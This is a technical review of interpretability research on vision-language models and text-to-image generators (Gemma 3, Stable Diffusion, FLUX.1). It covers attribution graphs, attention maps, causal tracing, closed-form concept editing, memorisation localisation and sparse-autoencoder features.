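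It isn't clear that this comparison favours transcoders. Within a layer, the sum of $f_i^{\ell}\,\mathbf{d}_i^{\ell}$ over features is the reconstructed MLP output minus a constant, and both methods reconstruct the same output about equally well. If the patch scores are plain sums, as the formula suggests, the two methods should give nearly the same scores. Any difference would come from the constants and reconstruction errors rather than from better features.

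As a control, the researchers paired irrelevant pictures with questions such as "What is 20 + 30?" Removing the highest-scoring patches barely changed the answer, but removing any other patches would presumably have had just as little effect, since the answer doesn't depend on the picture. The graphs were more informative here because they showed very few connections from image tokens to the answer.

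The hallucination test used 150 of Gemma's answers to questions from HaloQuest, a benchmark for visual hallucination. GPT-5 labelled 100 of them as hallucinated and 50 as correct. The researchers described each answer's graph with five numbers, such as the average length of its paths and the distance between the tokens they connect, and trained a simple classifier on these numbers.

The classifier reached an AUC of 0.68, which means that a hallucinated answer scored higher than a correct one in about 68% of pairs. Random guessing got 0.55 instead of the expected 0.5, so the measure is noisy with so few answers. The average token distance was 64.5 for hallucinated answers and 69.6 for correct ones, while path length was almost identical. Question or answer length could also affect token distance, and the study doesn't report a control for this.

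Like Yang and colleagues' work, the study lacks a quantitative test of whether one feature influences another in the way the graph predicts. Removing patches tests only whether a part of the picture matters, and the classifier tests only whether the graphs of wrong answers look slightly different. To test the predicted influences, researchers would have to change features in the original Gemma on many pictures and compare the effects with the predictions.

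The study also casts some doubt on how specific the features are. Only four of 40,960 features fired for a single word token, while about half fired for between 21 and 100 different tokens. Requiring a feature to fire for only one token is a harsh test, since a good "dog" feature should also fire for "puppy". More worryingly, 45 features fired for all 2,413 tokens tested.

Attribution graphs may also miss some causes of hallucination. *Where Hallucinations Live* (2026) studied five other VLMs, which convert pictures into discrete codes, and found a shared pattern of attention in the first layer, spread over many heads. An attribution graph takes attention weights as given, so it couldn't explain such a pattern if Gemma had one.

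Repeating the Gemma experiments is now easier because Google has released transcoders for every layer of Gemma 3 in five sizes, up to 27 billion parameters, according to the *Gemma Scope 2 Technical Paper* (2025). The transcoders would still have to reconstruct image tokens well. *MedGemma Circuit Tools* provides transcoders for MedGemma, a medical version of Gemma, but only for two layers, which isn't enough for a complete attribution graph.

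### What cross-layer transcoders would change

Yang and colleagues often saw many nearly identical visual features in a graph, partly because they trained a separate transcoder for each layer. A property that persists through ten layers can then appear as ten features. A cross-layer transcoder can represent it once, because each feature writes to its own layer and all later ones. On one text prompt, Ameisen and colleagues found that using a cross-layer transcoder shortened the average path through the graph from 3.7 steps to 2.3.

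The shorter graph may also be less accurate. In another example, features for Copenhagen and Denmark appeared to reinforce each other over several layers, but the cross-layer version did not show this. If Gemma gradually builds its "hand" and "five" features in the same way, a cross-layer graph could make the process look like a single step.

Cross-layer transcoders also need a lot of memory and compute. For Gemma's 34 layers, one would need 595 decoder matrices instead of 34. At 163,840 features per layer, these would contain about 250 billion numbers, compared with about 4 billion in Gemma itself, though a cross-layer transcoder can usually manage with fewer features. In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) offer open software that splits the features between processors and compresses the stored activations. They trained a cross-layer transcoder with 65,536 features per layer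 for a 1-billion-parameter language model in 17 hours on eight H100s. They tested the software only on text models, and their graphs still keep attention fixed.

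## Prompt words, stored concepts and learned features in Stable Diffusion

In Stable Diffusion 1 and 2, the prompt reaches the denoising U-Net only through its cross-attention layers, so researchers studying how a word affects the picture usually start with those layers.

### Making a map for each word

In a cross-attention layer, every position in the latent produces a query, and every token of the prompt supplies a key and a value. With $H$ for the vectors at the image positions and $X$ for the vectors from the text encoder, the layer computes

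$$F=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{(HW_q)(XW_k)^{\top}}{\sqrt d}\right),\qquad \text{output}=F\,(XW_v),$$

where $d$ is the length of a key. Each row of $F$ belongs to one image position and sums to 1.

In a simplified example, the prompt is "a red cube on a blue sphere" and only the tokens "cube" and "sphere" count. A position near the bottom of the picture might score 0 for "cube" and 2 for "sphere". The softmax turns these scores into weights, so the position receives 12% of the value for "cube" and 88% of the value for "sphere". The weights for "sphere" at all positions form a map of how strongly each part of the picture attends to that word.

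Stable Diffusion 1.4 has 128 cross-attention heads, so a run of 30 steps produces 3,840 such maps for each word. In a method called DAAM, Tang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *What the DAAM*, enlarge all the maps for word $k$ to the size of the picture and add them up:

$$D_k[x,y]=\sum_{t}\sum_{\ell}\sum_{j}\tilde F_t^{(\ell,j)}[x,y,k],$$

where $t$ runs over steps, $\ell$ over layers and $j$ over heads, and $\tilde F$ is an enlarged map.

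The DAAM paper tested the method on Stable Diffusion 2.0, using 100 pictures generated from ordinary captions and 100 from captions with the nouns swapped at random. Each object named in the prompt was outlined by hand. The score was the area shared by the outline and the part of the word's map above 40% of its maximum, divided by the total area the two covered. For common objects, DAAM averaged 64.8% with the ordinary captions and 60.8% with the altered ones. Marking the whole picture would have scored about 20%. Mask2Former, a model trained on labelled outlines, scored 84.0% and 80.0%, so DAAM finds objects fairly well for a method that involves no training. Human raters judged the maps for adjectives and verbs about as good as those for nouns, and the maps for numerals and adverbs somewhat worse.

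### What the maps don't show

A high attention weight means that a position received much of a word's value, but the value may not have changed anything there. A word can also influence positions where its weight is low, because self-attention and convolutions later spread information between positions. Even before cross-attention, each token in CLIP's text encoder can take in information from earlier tokens, so the vector for "shovel" may already contain information from "rusty".

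One of Tang and colleagues' own experiments shows how much the maps can leave out. They changed "rusty" to "metallic" or "wooden" in the prompt "a rusty shovel sitting in a clean shed", but kept every cross-attention map from the original prompt. The shed turned grey or wooden along with the shovel. Since the maps were identical, the difference must have come from the values. The map for "rusty" covered much of the background, so the adjective may have affected the shed directly, or it may have acted through the vectors for later words. Setting the adjective's weight to zero outside the shovel would help distinguish these two routes.

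The maps also overlap more when a prompt names two similar things. Across 1,000 prompts, the average overlap between the two words' maps was 46.7% for similar pairs, such as "a giraffe and a zebra", and 22.9% for others, such as "a cake and a bus". Both objects appeared in 52% of pictures for similar pairs and 61% for the others. More than 70% of the pictures were right where the overlap was low, and at most 36% were where it was high. Overlapping attention may cause the model to leave out an object, but the omission could also cause the overlap. If the model draws only a giraffe for some other reason, the maps for both words will fall on that one animal.

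Adding up all the attention maps hides which heads and denoising steps mattered. *Selective Aggregation of Attention Maps Improves Diffusion-Based Visual Interpretation* (2026) uses only the heads most relevant to a concept, and *Attention Dynamics in Diffusion Models* (2026) separates the steps so that users can follow a word through the generation process. Both approaches give more detailed maps, but they still only observe attention rather than intervene on it.

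### Restoring one layer at a time

In *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) applied causal tracing, a form of activation patching, to Stable Diffusion. They compared three runs. The clean run uses the original prompt, such as "a house in the style of Van Gogh". The corrupted run adds random noise to the embedding of "Van Gogh", which removes the style from the picture. The restored run also corrupts the embedding, but replaces one layer's activations with those from the clean run at every denoising step. If the picture matches the caption again, they count that layer as causal. They measured the match with CLIP-Score, the similarity between CLIP's vectors for the picture and the caption, and set the threshold from human judgements on ten prompts per attribute.

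In the text encoder, only the self-attention sublayer of the first of the 12 blocks, at the last token of the subject, could restore the picture. This was true for style, objects, colour and action. Similar experiments on language models had located facts mainly in MLPs in the middle layers.

Many of the U-Net's 70 layers could restore the picture, and which layers could do so varied by attribute. The first self-attention layer restored only style, of the four attributes, while a cross-attention layer in the middle of the network restored action. Overall, cross-attention mattered less than self-attention and the convolutional blocks.

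The U-Net result is hard to interpret because, by step 20, the clean run has already spent 19 steps generating an image in Van Gogh's style. A layer's activations therefore contain the partly formed image as well as anything the layer itself contributes, and copying them into another run may transfer the style from that image rather than retrieve it from the weights. Another test by Basu and colleagues supports this reading. Even when they added noise to the entire prompt embedding, restoring the clean activations of certain layers produced nearly the original image, and they note that these layers can bypass the prompt altogether.

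The text encoder only turns "Van Gogh" into vectors, and the U-Net still has to draw the swirling brushstrokes. The decisive sublayer therefore seems to select the style rather than store it. This difference matters when the aim is to remove something from the model.

### Rewriting a matrix in one step

Because the sublayer ends in a single matrix, Basu and colleagues could edit it with a formula instead of further training. Their method, Diff-QuickFix, takes pairs of captions, for example one with "Van Gogh" and one with plain "painting". For pair $i$, $k_i$ is the vector that enters the matrix for the first caption, and $v_i$ is the vector that the old matrix $W'$ outputs for the second. The new matrix $W$ minimises

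$$\sum_i\lVert Wk_i-v_i\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert W-W'\rVert^2,$$

which has the exact solution

$$W=\Big(\lambda W'+\sum_i v_ik_i^{\top}\Big)\Big(\lambda I+\sum_i k_ik_i^{\top}\Big)^{-1}.$$

The first term of the objective makes "Van Gogh" produce the output for "painting", and the second keeps $W$ close to the old matrix.

Suppose the matrix and vectors are single numbers, with $W'=3$, $k=2$ and $v=2$, so the old output is 6 and the target is 2. With $\lambda=1$, the new weight is (3 + 4) / (1 + 4) = 1.4, which gives an output of 2.8. With $\lambda=0.1$, the output is 2.1, closer to the target. In the full matrix, an edit from one pair has no effect on any input perpendicular to $k$, so unrelated words can keep their meaning. "Monet" is probably not perpendicular to "Van Gogh", but Basu and colleagues report that Monet's style remained after they removed Van Gogh's.

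An edit takes less than a second, about a thousand times faster than the fine-tuning methods used for comparison, and removes concepts about as well by CLIP-Score. Another edit updated the president of the United States from Donald Trump to Joe Biden, which was correct in 2023. The generated pictures' CLIP-Score with the old fact fell from 0.28 to 0.23, and with the new fact it rose from 0.22 to 0.29. Applying the same formula to any of the other 11 self-attention layers hardly changed the model, which is good evidence that the tracing found the right place to edit in the text encoder.

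### Giving a few layers a different prompt

Causal tracing worked less well on newer models. In *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Basu, Rezaei and colleagues (2024) found no single decisive layer in the text encoders of SDXL, a larger successor to Stable Diffusion 2, or DeepFloyd, which uses the T5 text encoder. They conclude that such a layer appears only when a model's sole text encoder is a CLIP encoder. SDXL has two encoders, and restoring a layer in one may not be enough because the other still passes on the corrupted word. In the U-Nets, only about 5% of SDXL's layers could restore the picture, and none of DeepFloyd's had a strong effect.

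LocoGen gives a few adjacent cross-attention layers a different prompt from the rest. For example, most layers receive "a house in the style of Van Gogh", while the chosen layers receive the same prompt without the artist. If the style disappears from the image, those layers control it. Testing only adjacent layers keeps the search manageable. SDXL has 70 cross-attention layers, which allow 54,740 combinations of three but only 68 sets of three adjacent layers.

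The table gives the first layer of the controlling group, which contained between two and five layers.

| Model | Style | Objects | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| SDXL | 45 | 15 | 45 |

Five people compared 132 pairs of pictures from before and after the change, and confirmed the intended effect in 92.6% of cases.

This is consistent with the earlier result that cross-attention mattered little, because the experiments test different things. Causal tracing tests whether restoring one layer is enough to bring the style back, while LocoGen tests whether the style remains when a few layers don't receive it. A layer that can't restore the style alone can still matter in LocoGen if the style depends on that layer together with others.

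OpenJourney, a fine-tuned version of Stable Diffusion, has the same controlling layers as version 1.5. Basu and colleagues take this as a sign that where these layers are depends more on the architecture than on the training data. But OpenJourney also started from Stable Diffusion's weights, so a model of the same design trained from scratch would be a better test.

DeepFloyd is an exception because its controlling layers depend on the prompt. "The British Monarch" is controlled from layer 6 and "the President of the United States" from layer 12. Closed-form edits also work poorly on DeepFloyd. The edit changes only the last token of the subject, which is enough for a CLIP encoder because each token takes in information from the tokens before it. In DeepFloyd's T5 encoder, information flows in both directions, so later tokens can also carry the attribute. The layer numbers don't transfer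 to FLUX.1 either, because its text and image streams share attention instead of using separate cross-attention layers.

In the other models, the researchers edited the key and value matrices of the controlling layers with a similar formula, LocoEdit. This removed styles and objects, updated facts, and worked better than editing every layer of the U-Net. CLIP-Score for style dropped less in Stable Diffusion 2.1 and SDXL than in version 1.5. In version 1.5, they could also remove a style by switching off 50 to 100 of the 1,280 neurons in the relevant key and value outputs. They chose the neurons whose activations differed most between prompts with and without the artist. Switching off more neurons removed more of the style but made the pictures worse, presumably because the same neurons serve other purposes. *Empty SPACE* (2026) continues this line of work with an iterative formula that makes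 sparse edits to cross-attention and takes a list of concepts to preserve.

All these searches look for components that help produce a concept. *Unveiling Concept Attribution in Diffusion Models* (2025) estimates how much each component contributes to a concept and finds that some suppress it. Ablating these strengthens the concept, while ablating the helpful ones erases it. A search for only the layers needed to produce Van Gogh's style would miss the components that suppress it.

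### Concept directions inside the heads

A layer or head is still a large unit that probably handles many concepts. In *Mechanistic dissection of cross-attention subspaces in text-to-image diffusion models*, Bae, Jo and colleagues (2026) divide the heads into smaller parts. *Not All Steps Matter* (Bandara, Kumari and Cheung, 2026) describes their method and builds on it.

The method works on the fixed matrix $W_{OV}^{(h)}$ of each head $h$, which combines the value and output matrices. Singular value decomposition rewrites this matrix as a sum of simple components,

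$$W_{OV}^{(h)}=\sum_i \sigma_i\,\mathbf u_i\mathbf v_i^{\top}.$$

Component $i$ measures how strongly the prompt vectors match the pattern $\mathbf u_i$, scales the match by $\sigma_i$ and writes the result along $\mathbf v_i$. To find the components for nudity, Bae and colleagues take the difference between the average text vectors for prompts such as "a photo of a nude woman" and "a photo of a woman", project it onto each $\mathbf u_i$ and multiply by $\sigma_i$.

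Suppose the difference is (0.2, 0.9) and a head has two components. The first responds to (1, 0) with a strength of 3, and the second to (0, 1) with a strength of 1. Their scores are 0.6 and 0.9, so the second component matters more for nudity even though it is weaker overall. Computing these scores doesn't require generating an image, because the prompt vectors and the matrices stay fixed during a run. This makes the method one of the few ways to trace a concept's route largely from a generator's weights. To remove the concept, the researchers delete the highest-scoring components, typically the top 20%, while the model runs.

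On a set of prompts designed to make protected models generate nude images, deletion reduced the success rate in Stable Diffusion 1.4 from 69.8% to 18.5%. Bandara and colleagues reduced it further, to 10.9%, by deleting fewer components and suppressing them less at steps where the concept was weak. This is odd, because the original method suppresses all the same components at least as strongly. Perhaps it also deletes components that inhibit nudity, like those in *Unveiling Concept Attribution in Diffusion Models*. The difference could also be partly chance.

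### Whether memorised pictures have a location

Stable Diffusion sometimes reproduces a training picture almost exactly when given its original caption, which researchers call verbatim memorisation. In template memorisation, the output stays very close to a training picture but varies in small ways. Memorised pictures are a better test of localisation than styles, because researchers can compare the output with a known original instead of judging whether it looks like a Van Gogh.

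*Finding NeMo* (2024) searched for the neurons responsible for memorisation in the value matrices of the cross-attention layers. In most verbatim cases, switching off a small number of neurons stopped the copying. The search took an average of 14.2 seconds per prompt for verbatim cases and 43.7 seconds for template cases, which often required switching off more neurons. For some prompts, the memorisation was spread over many neurons in several layers, and switching off a substantial number of them did not stop it.

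Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2025), in *Finding Dori*, argue that even the successful cases don't show that memorisation is local. Their disagreement with the other paper comes from an experiment that starts with the responsible neurons already switched off, so that the original caption no longer produces the copy. Without changing the model further, the researchers adjust the text embedding, the list of vectors that the U-Net receives, to try to recover the picture. Small changes to the original embedding were enough, which should be impossible if the switched-off neurons held the picture.

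They also found that different embeddings can trigger the same picture through different activations, and that different pruning methods select different weights for it. These results suggest that the neurons found by *Finding NeMo* are part of one way the U-Net generates the picture, and that it can still generate it in other ways.

This argument depends on the same search failing on pictures the model has not memorised. The text embedding in Stable Diffusion 1.4 contains 77 × 768 = 59,136 numbers, which might give an optimiser enough freedom to describe such a picture. The changes are small, however, which supports the paper's argument because it leaves little room for a new description.

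Lian, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization Lives in a Few Attention Heads*, defend a version of the local view. Their method uses the fact that Stable Diffusion normally predicts the noise twice at each step, once with the prompt and once without, and exaggerates the difference:

$$\hat\epsilon=\epsilon(x_t)+w\,\big(\epsilon(x_t,c)-\epsilon(x_t)\big),$$

where $c$ is the prompt and $w$ sets its influence. For each head, the researchers compare the attention maps from the two predictions. The score is 1 minus the cosine similarity of the maps, so a head whose attention changes greatly with the prompt scores high.

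With memorised prompts, the first four cross-attention layers contained more heads with unusually high scores. The cut-off for "unusually high" is lenient, at 0.15 times the interquartile range above the upper quartile, whereas statisticians commonly use 1.5 times. The ablation is more convincing, because suppressing the three highest-scoring heads in a layer greatly reduced the generated image's similarity to the training picture, while suppressing the three lowest hardly changed it. Suppressing three random heads had a moderate effect, which makes sense because Stable Diffusion 1.4 has only eight heads per cross-attention layer, so a random three will usually include at least one of the top three.

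Lian and colleagues' ablation tests only whether memorised prompts still trigger copying, so it doesn't answer the objection in *Finding Dori*. A few heads may well carry the signal from a particular caption. To show that memorisation is located in those heads, the researchers would have to suppress them, then search for an embedding that still reproduces the image and find none.

Current evidence favours *Finding Dori*'s account of where memorised pictures are stored, but the method in *Finding NeMo* is still a quick way to stop a known caption from producing a copy. Blocking known captions may be enough for a company that runs the model behind its own interface and controls what reaches the U-Net, but it isn't enough for one that publishes the weights, because anyone can then search for another embedding that produces the same picture.

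Concept removal has a similar weakness. Unified Concept Editing changes the key and value matrices with a closed-form formula, much as LocoEdit does. Bandara and colleagues found that 38.0% of the adversarial prompts still produced nudity after such an edit, down from 69.8% before. They also cite Lu and colleagues (2026), who found that many removal methods steer the model away from a concept without destroying it.

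### Features from sparse autoencoders

The experiments described so far start with a chosen concept, such as nudity or Van Gogh's style. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) can learn features without one, but in an image generator they have to handle activations from every denoising step.

In *One-Step Is Enough*, Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2025) avoided this difficulty by studying SDXL Turbo, a version of SDXL that can generate an image in a single step. They trained SAEs on what each of four transformer blocks in the U-Net adds to its input. Three of the blocks had recognisable roles. One, in the part that shrinks the latent, mainly affected composition. In the part that enlarges it again, one block added local detail and the next affected colour, lighting and style. Strengthening or removing a feature changed the image accordingly, so the features have a causal effect. Without further training,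 the SAEs also worked on versions that take several steps.

These roles describe what each block mostly does, but a change won't always work best in the expected block. In *DreamReader*, which presents a toolkit for experiments on image generators, Prakash, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) trained a small intervention on about 1,000 examples to add spectacles to pictures from SDXL Turbo. It worked for a picture of Simba when they applied it in the shrinking part of the U-Net, but for Jack Sparrow it worked best in the enlarging part, and for some other prompts it remained unreliable. This suggests that the best place for an edit depends on the picture, as it did in DeepFloyd, though the evidence is indirect because the intervention didn't use SAE features.

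*SAeUron* (Cywiński and Deja, 2025) uses SAE features to remove concepts. The SAEs were trained on Stable Diffusion's activations from many denoising steps, so that one set of features covers the whole run. To remove a concept, Cywiński and Deja choose features that are much more active for it than for other concepts, and multiply those features by a negative number when they are active. They report better results than earlier methods on UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark for removing styles and objects, and found styles easier to remove. A single SAE can also remove several concepts at once, and the method worked fairly well against adversarial prompts.

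The method can remove only what the SAE has learned to separate, and a second SAE may learn different features, as happened with CLIP. It also leaves the model's weights unchanged, so anyone who downloads the model can run it without the SAE. The method therefore works better as a safeguard for a hosted service than for a model with published weights.

### When composition and style are set

Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025) used SAEs to find out when each property of the image becomes fixed during generation. Before Stable Diffusion had completed its first denoising step, the positions of the active features already predicted the final composition surprisingly well, although the latent was still almost pure noise. They then altered features at different stages. Early changes could move objects. Changes in the middle of the run no longer affected composition but still affected style,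 and changes near the end affected only fine texture.

Bandara and colleagues reached a compatible result by measuring, at each of 30 steps in Stable Diffusion 1.4, how much adding a concept to the prompt changed the output of the cross-attention heads. They tested 36 concepts in three groups: objects, styles, and what they call content (things like nudity, violence and drug use, rather than layout). On average, half of the total change had accumulated by about step 4 for content, step 6 for objects and step 9 for styles. The order was the same in SDXL.

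A decline in this signal doesn't prove that it stops affecting the picture, so they also deleted the components for nudity during only part of the run. The table gives the share of adversarial prompts that still produced a nude picture.

| Steps with deletion | Nude pictures (%) | Share of the nudity signal (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.8 | |
| 0–5 | 37.9 | 43 |
| 5–10 | 57.6 | 23 |
| 10–20 | 63.2 | 22 |
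| 20–30 | 67.4 | 12 |
| All | 18.5 | 100 |

Deleting the components only in the first few steps achieved 62% of the reduction in nudity that came from deleting them in every step. Deleting them only in the last ten steps had almost no effect on nudity, and it reduced the match between ordinary prompts and their pictures more than deleting them in any other window did.

They report this experiment only for nudity. The claim that keeping out a style requires suppression throughout the run is therefore based on the size of the signal and on Tinaz and colleagues' interventions, which changed SAE features rather than cross-attention. A strong late signal for "watercolour" might just reflect what the picture already contains.

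## Attribution graphs and relation circuits in diffusion transformers

FLUX.1, an image generator from Black Forest Labs, is an MM-DiT with 57 blocks. The first 19, called double-stream blocks, use separate weights for text and image tokens, which interact only through joint attention. The other 38, called single-stream blocks, combine all the tokens into one sequence and use shared weights. At 512 by 512 pixels, the model processes 1,024 image tokens and 512 text tokens.

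The vector for "stop sign" in a prompt may already contain information from the partly generated image by the time it affects an image token. *DifFRACT* uses attribution graphs to trace this two-way exchange between text and image in FLUX.1[schnell], a version of FLUX.1 that generates an image in four denoising steps.

### Adapting the graphs to FLUX.1

The researchers trained 32 transcoders with 49,152 features each, one each for the image and text streams in blocks 0 to 15. Because activations change between denoising steps, each transcoder also takes the step as an input and uses it to rescale and shift the vector it encodes. In the two blocks where they tested this, the step input hardly mattered for the image stream. In the text stream, a transcoder without it had about twice the error in one block and needed 3.5 to 5.3 times as many active features in the other.

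With attention weights and normalisation factors fixed, as in the graphs for Gemma 3, the contribution of a source feature $s$ to a target feature $f^*$ is

$$A_{s\to f^*}=z_s\,(\mathbf g\odot\boldsymbol\gamma)^{\top}\mathbf d_s,$$

where $z_s$ is the source's activation and $\mathbf d_s$ is its decoder vector. The gate $\boldsymbol\gamma$ is a list of numbers by which the block multiplies its MLP output, and it stays constant within a step. The gradient $\mathbf g$ gives the effect on the target of a small change at the source's position. For example, with $\mathbf d_s=(1, 0.5)$, $\boldsymbol\gamma=(0.4, 2)$ and $\mathbf g=(1, 0.2)$, each unit of activation contributes 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6, so an activation of 3 contributes 1.8.

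The same formula also covers edges between text and image, because joint attention carries gradients from image features to text tokens and from text features to image tokens.

A graph explains the input to one feature at one position and one denoising step, not a whole image. Building one takes about 40 minutes on an H100. The program then sums each feature's contributions over all positions, which can hide contributions that cancel out, and prunes the graph to a median of 310 nodes for an image-stream target.

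Much of the input to image features remains unexplained. Excluding a constant, features account for an average of 84% of the input to text-stream targets but only 46% of the input to image-stream targets. Another 30% of the image-stream input comes from error terms, which include both the transcoders' errors and features that the search left out because of its limited budget. The prompt and latent embeddings account for 12%, and thresholds and pruning remove the rest.

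The researchers also checked the graphs against the original model, which the studies of Gemma 3 did not do. They removed single features from FLUX.1 and compared the effects on other features with the graphs' predictions. On 30 targets, the rank correlation was 0.66 with a small search budget and 0.69 with a budget three times as large, close to the 0.72 that Ameisen and colleagues found in a language model. Replacing all 32 MLPs with transcoders was less successful. The final latents had an average cosine similarity of 0.78 with the originals, and the pictures kept their composition but differed in fine detail.

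### From text to image in four steps

To see how the graphs change during generation, the researchers built one for each of 20 image-stream features at all four steps, using a different prompt for each feature. Across these 80 graphs, the share of attribution from text-stream sources fell from 89.9% at the first step to 5.4% at the last. The trend was the same for all 20 features. The table gives the image stream's share and the share of edges that connect the two streams, both for this model and for replications on two others.

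| Model | Image stream's share, first → last step (%) | Edges between streams, first → last step (%) |
|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1[schnell] | 10.1 → 94.6 | 14.9 → 2.0 |
| FLUX.1[dev] | 22.1 → 93.9 | 10.7 → 2.2 |
| SD3.5-medium | 8.5 → 63.9 | 21.5 → 12.4 |

The low image share at the start is expected, because the latent is pure noise. The shift is consistent with the SAE results on Stable Diffusion, where composition became fixed first. The graphs also show where in the network the shift happens, and the replications suggest that its extent depends on the model.

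The causal check used text-stream features for "cat" on 12 prompts with three random seeds each. Suppressing these features in the first two steps removed the cat from 72.2% of the images, while suppressing them in the last two steps never removed it. This shows the text stream's influence on the cat ends early. Late changes to the cat features in the image stream might still have an effect.

To suppress a feature here, the researchers multiplied its activation by −30, so it pushed thirty times as hard in the opposite direction, whereas ablation would multiply the activation by 0. Other experiments used factors from −10 to −80. An attribution graph describes the model near its normal state, so success with such large changes is better evidence that a feature can control the picture than that the graph gives the right size for any edge.

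### The white stop sign

When prompted for a white stop sign, FLUX.1[schnell] usually draws a red one. A feature at layer 10 of the image stream responds to red regions on any object. In the feature's attribution graph for this prompt, text features that associate "stop sign" with red increase its activation, and features for "white" decrease it.

Suppose the "stop sign" features contribute 6 to the red feature, the "white" features −2.5, and everything else −1. The total is 2.5, so the red feature is active and the sign comes out red. Without the "stop sign" features, the total would be −3.5 and the red feature would be inactive.

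The researchers tested this on prompts for a white stop sign, a black ladybug and a blue pomegranate, with 30 seeds each. Suppressing only the red feature produced the requested colour in a minority of images. Also suppressing three of the associated text features raised this to 26 to 30 of the 30 images for each prompt.

Changing four features might work better than changing one simply because it is a bigger change. To test this, the researchers kept the same red feature in every set of four and compared several ways of choosing the other three. They added five prompts, for a total of 240 images per condition, and one annotator labelled the images without knowing the condition.

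| How the companions were chosen | Requested colour (%) | Still red (%) | Object destroyed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 36.2 | 62.9 | 0.8 |
| Red feature only | 56.2 | 43.8 | 0.0 |
| Most active on the prompt | 64.2 | 35.4 | 0.4 |
| Largest difference from a neutral prompt | 23.3 | 0.8 | 75.8 |
| Most often active together with the red feature | 76.7 | 1.7 | 21.7 |
| Attribution graph | 82.1 | 4.2 | 13.8 |

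The graph produced the requested colour 82.1% of the time and co-activation 76.7%, but the difference was not statistically significant. The graph's main advantage was that it destroyed fewer objects, but this is also uncertain. When a vision-language model relabelled the images, the gap in destroyed objects was 2.5 points instead of 7.9 and was not significant.

The averages also depend heavily on single prompts. The graph's choice destroyed the object in all 30 images of a blue strawberry, but in only three of the 210 images from the other seven prompts. *DifFRACT* suggests that the strawberry disappears along with its association with red because the colour is part of what makes it recognisable.

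The replications favour the graph more clearly. They count only images in which the unmodified model drew the usual colour.

| Model and selection method | Requested colour (%) | Object destroyed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1[dev], graph | 81.9 | 7.2 |
| FLUX.1[dev], co-activation | 62.7 | 31.3 |
| SD3.5-medium, graph | 65.7 | 33.3 |
| SD3.5-medium, co-activation | 41.4 | 57.6 |

Only the same vision-language model judged the FLUX.1[dev] images. Its judgments matched the annotator's on 88% of the FLUX.1[schnell] images, so the large gaps on FLUX.1[dev] are probably real, but human labels are needed to confirm them.

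### Turning a dog into a cat

Attribution graphs also contain negative edges, which a ranking by activation can't reveal. The graph of an image-stream cat feature includes a text feature that fires on "dog" and has many negative edges to cat features. If this text feature suppresses cats, reversing it while weakening the dog should produce a cat. The researchers tried this on 12 scenes containing a dog, using three seeds for each.

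| Features changed | Multiplied by | Images with a cat |
|---|---|---|
| The suppressor | −60 | 0 of 36 |
| Dog features | −60 | 1 of 36 |
| Dog features and the suppressor | −20 and −30 | 13 of 36 |

The combined change produced a cat in 36.1% of images, far more often than either change alone, but it also used weaker factors. Perhaps multiplying the dog features by −60 damages the picture so much that no animal can replace the dog, whereas multiplying them by −20 would sometimes produce a cat even with the suppressor unchanged. The experiment needs a condition that tests this. Without it, the result is only moderate evidence for the suppressor, as the researchers acknowledge.

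Graphs can also identify features that affect an object's appearance without representing the object itself. For the prompt "a baseball bat on a table", the researchers compared features that fire on "baseball bat" with features from the graph that fire on related words such as "batter" and "glove". Suppressing the related features left a plain stick in 87.5% of images. Suppressing the bat features did so in 27.1%, and more often replaced or removed the object. When the vision-language model judged the images, the figure for the related features was only 37.5%, because the model still classified many of the sticks as clear baseball bats. Both judges found plain sticks more often when the related features were suppressed, but they differed on the size of the effect.

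A test on reflections included a better control. Two image-stream features, at layers 11 and 12, fire on reflections in water, and the layer-11 feature was the main source in the layer-12 feature's graph. Suppressing the layer-11 feature removed or weakened the reflection in 44 images and left the water intact in 38 of them. Suppressing the layer-12 feature left the water intact in only 18 of 48. Suppressing two other layer-11 features, whose contributions in the graph were about 1% as large as the first one's, changed none of 85 images. Multiplying a feature by a large factor therefore doesn't disturb the picture by itself, although multiplying a weakly active feature by −30 may still be a small change.

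### Words that don't reach the picture

FLUX.1[schnell] usually draws a cat when the prompt asks for "a room without a cat". The text stream has features for emptiness that fire on "without", so *DifFRACT* concludes that the model represents the negation correctly in text but fails to pass it to the image stream. Amplifying those features thirtyfold left the cat out of 12.5% of 80 images, compared with 8.75% without amplification. Reversing the features for "cat" left it out of all 80.

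The emptiness features may also not represent the absence of a cat. They fire on words like "abandoned" too, and an abandoned room can have a cat in it. When the prompt asked for a room with a cat, amplifying the features removed the cat in only 1.25% of images. They may have little influence on which objects appear, in which case no information was lost between the streams.

Counting fails differently. The number features seem to encode a rough order from fewer to more, but not an exact count. On prompts for five objects, the average image contained 5.31. Amplifying the features for "three" lowered the average to 4.33, and amplifying those for "seven" raised it to 8.05. But amplifying those for "five" moved the average further from five, to 6.44.

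### Layers with unequal roles

The graphs cover only the first 16 blocks. *FAIRFLOW* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested the full depth of FLUX.1[dev] and Stable Diffusion 3 to find where gender and race stereotypes enter pictures of people in different occupations.

They generated two pictures from the same noise, with prompts that named the same occupation but differed in gender or race. They then ran the first prompt again, replacing the output of one layer at the image tokens with its output from the second run, during the early part of generation only. The layer's score is

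$$C(\ell)=1-\mathrm{LPIPS}\big(x_\ell^{\,s\leftarrow t},\,x^{t}\big),$$

where $x_\ell^{\,s\leftarrow t}$ is the patched picture, $x^{t}$ is the second picture, and LPIPS measures how different two pictures look. A high score means that replacing this one layer brings the pictures close together.

In FLUX.1[dev], the scores peaked at layers 2, 18, 26 and 54. In Stable Diffusion 3, the peaks were less distinct, and Chen and colleagues selected layers 0, 1, 3, 19, 21 and 22. They assume that changing one attribute in the prompt leaves the rest of the picture fairly stable. But LPIPS compares whole pictures, so a layer that transfers the pose or the background can score as high as one that transfers gender. A classifier for the attribute would measure the transfer more directly.

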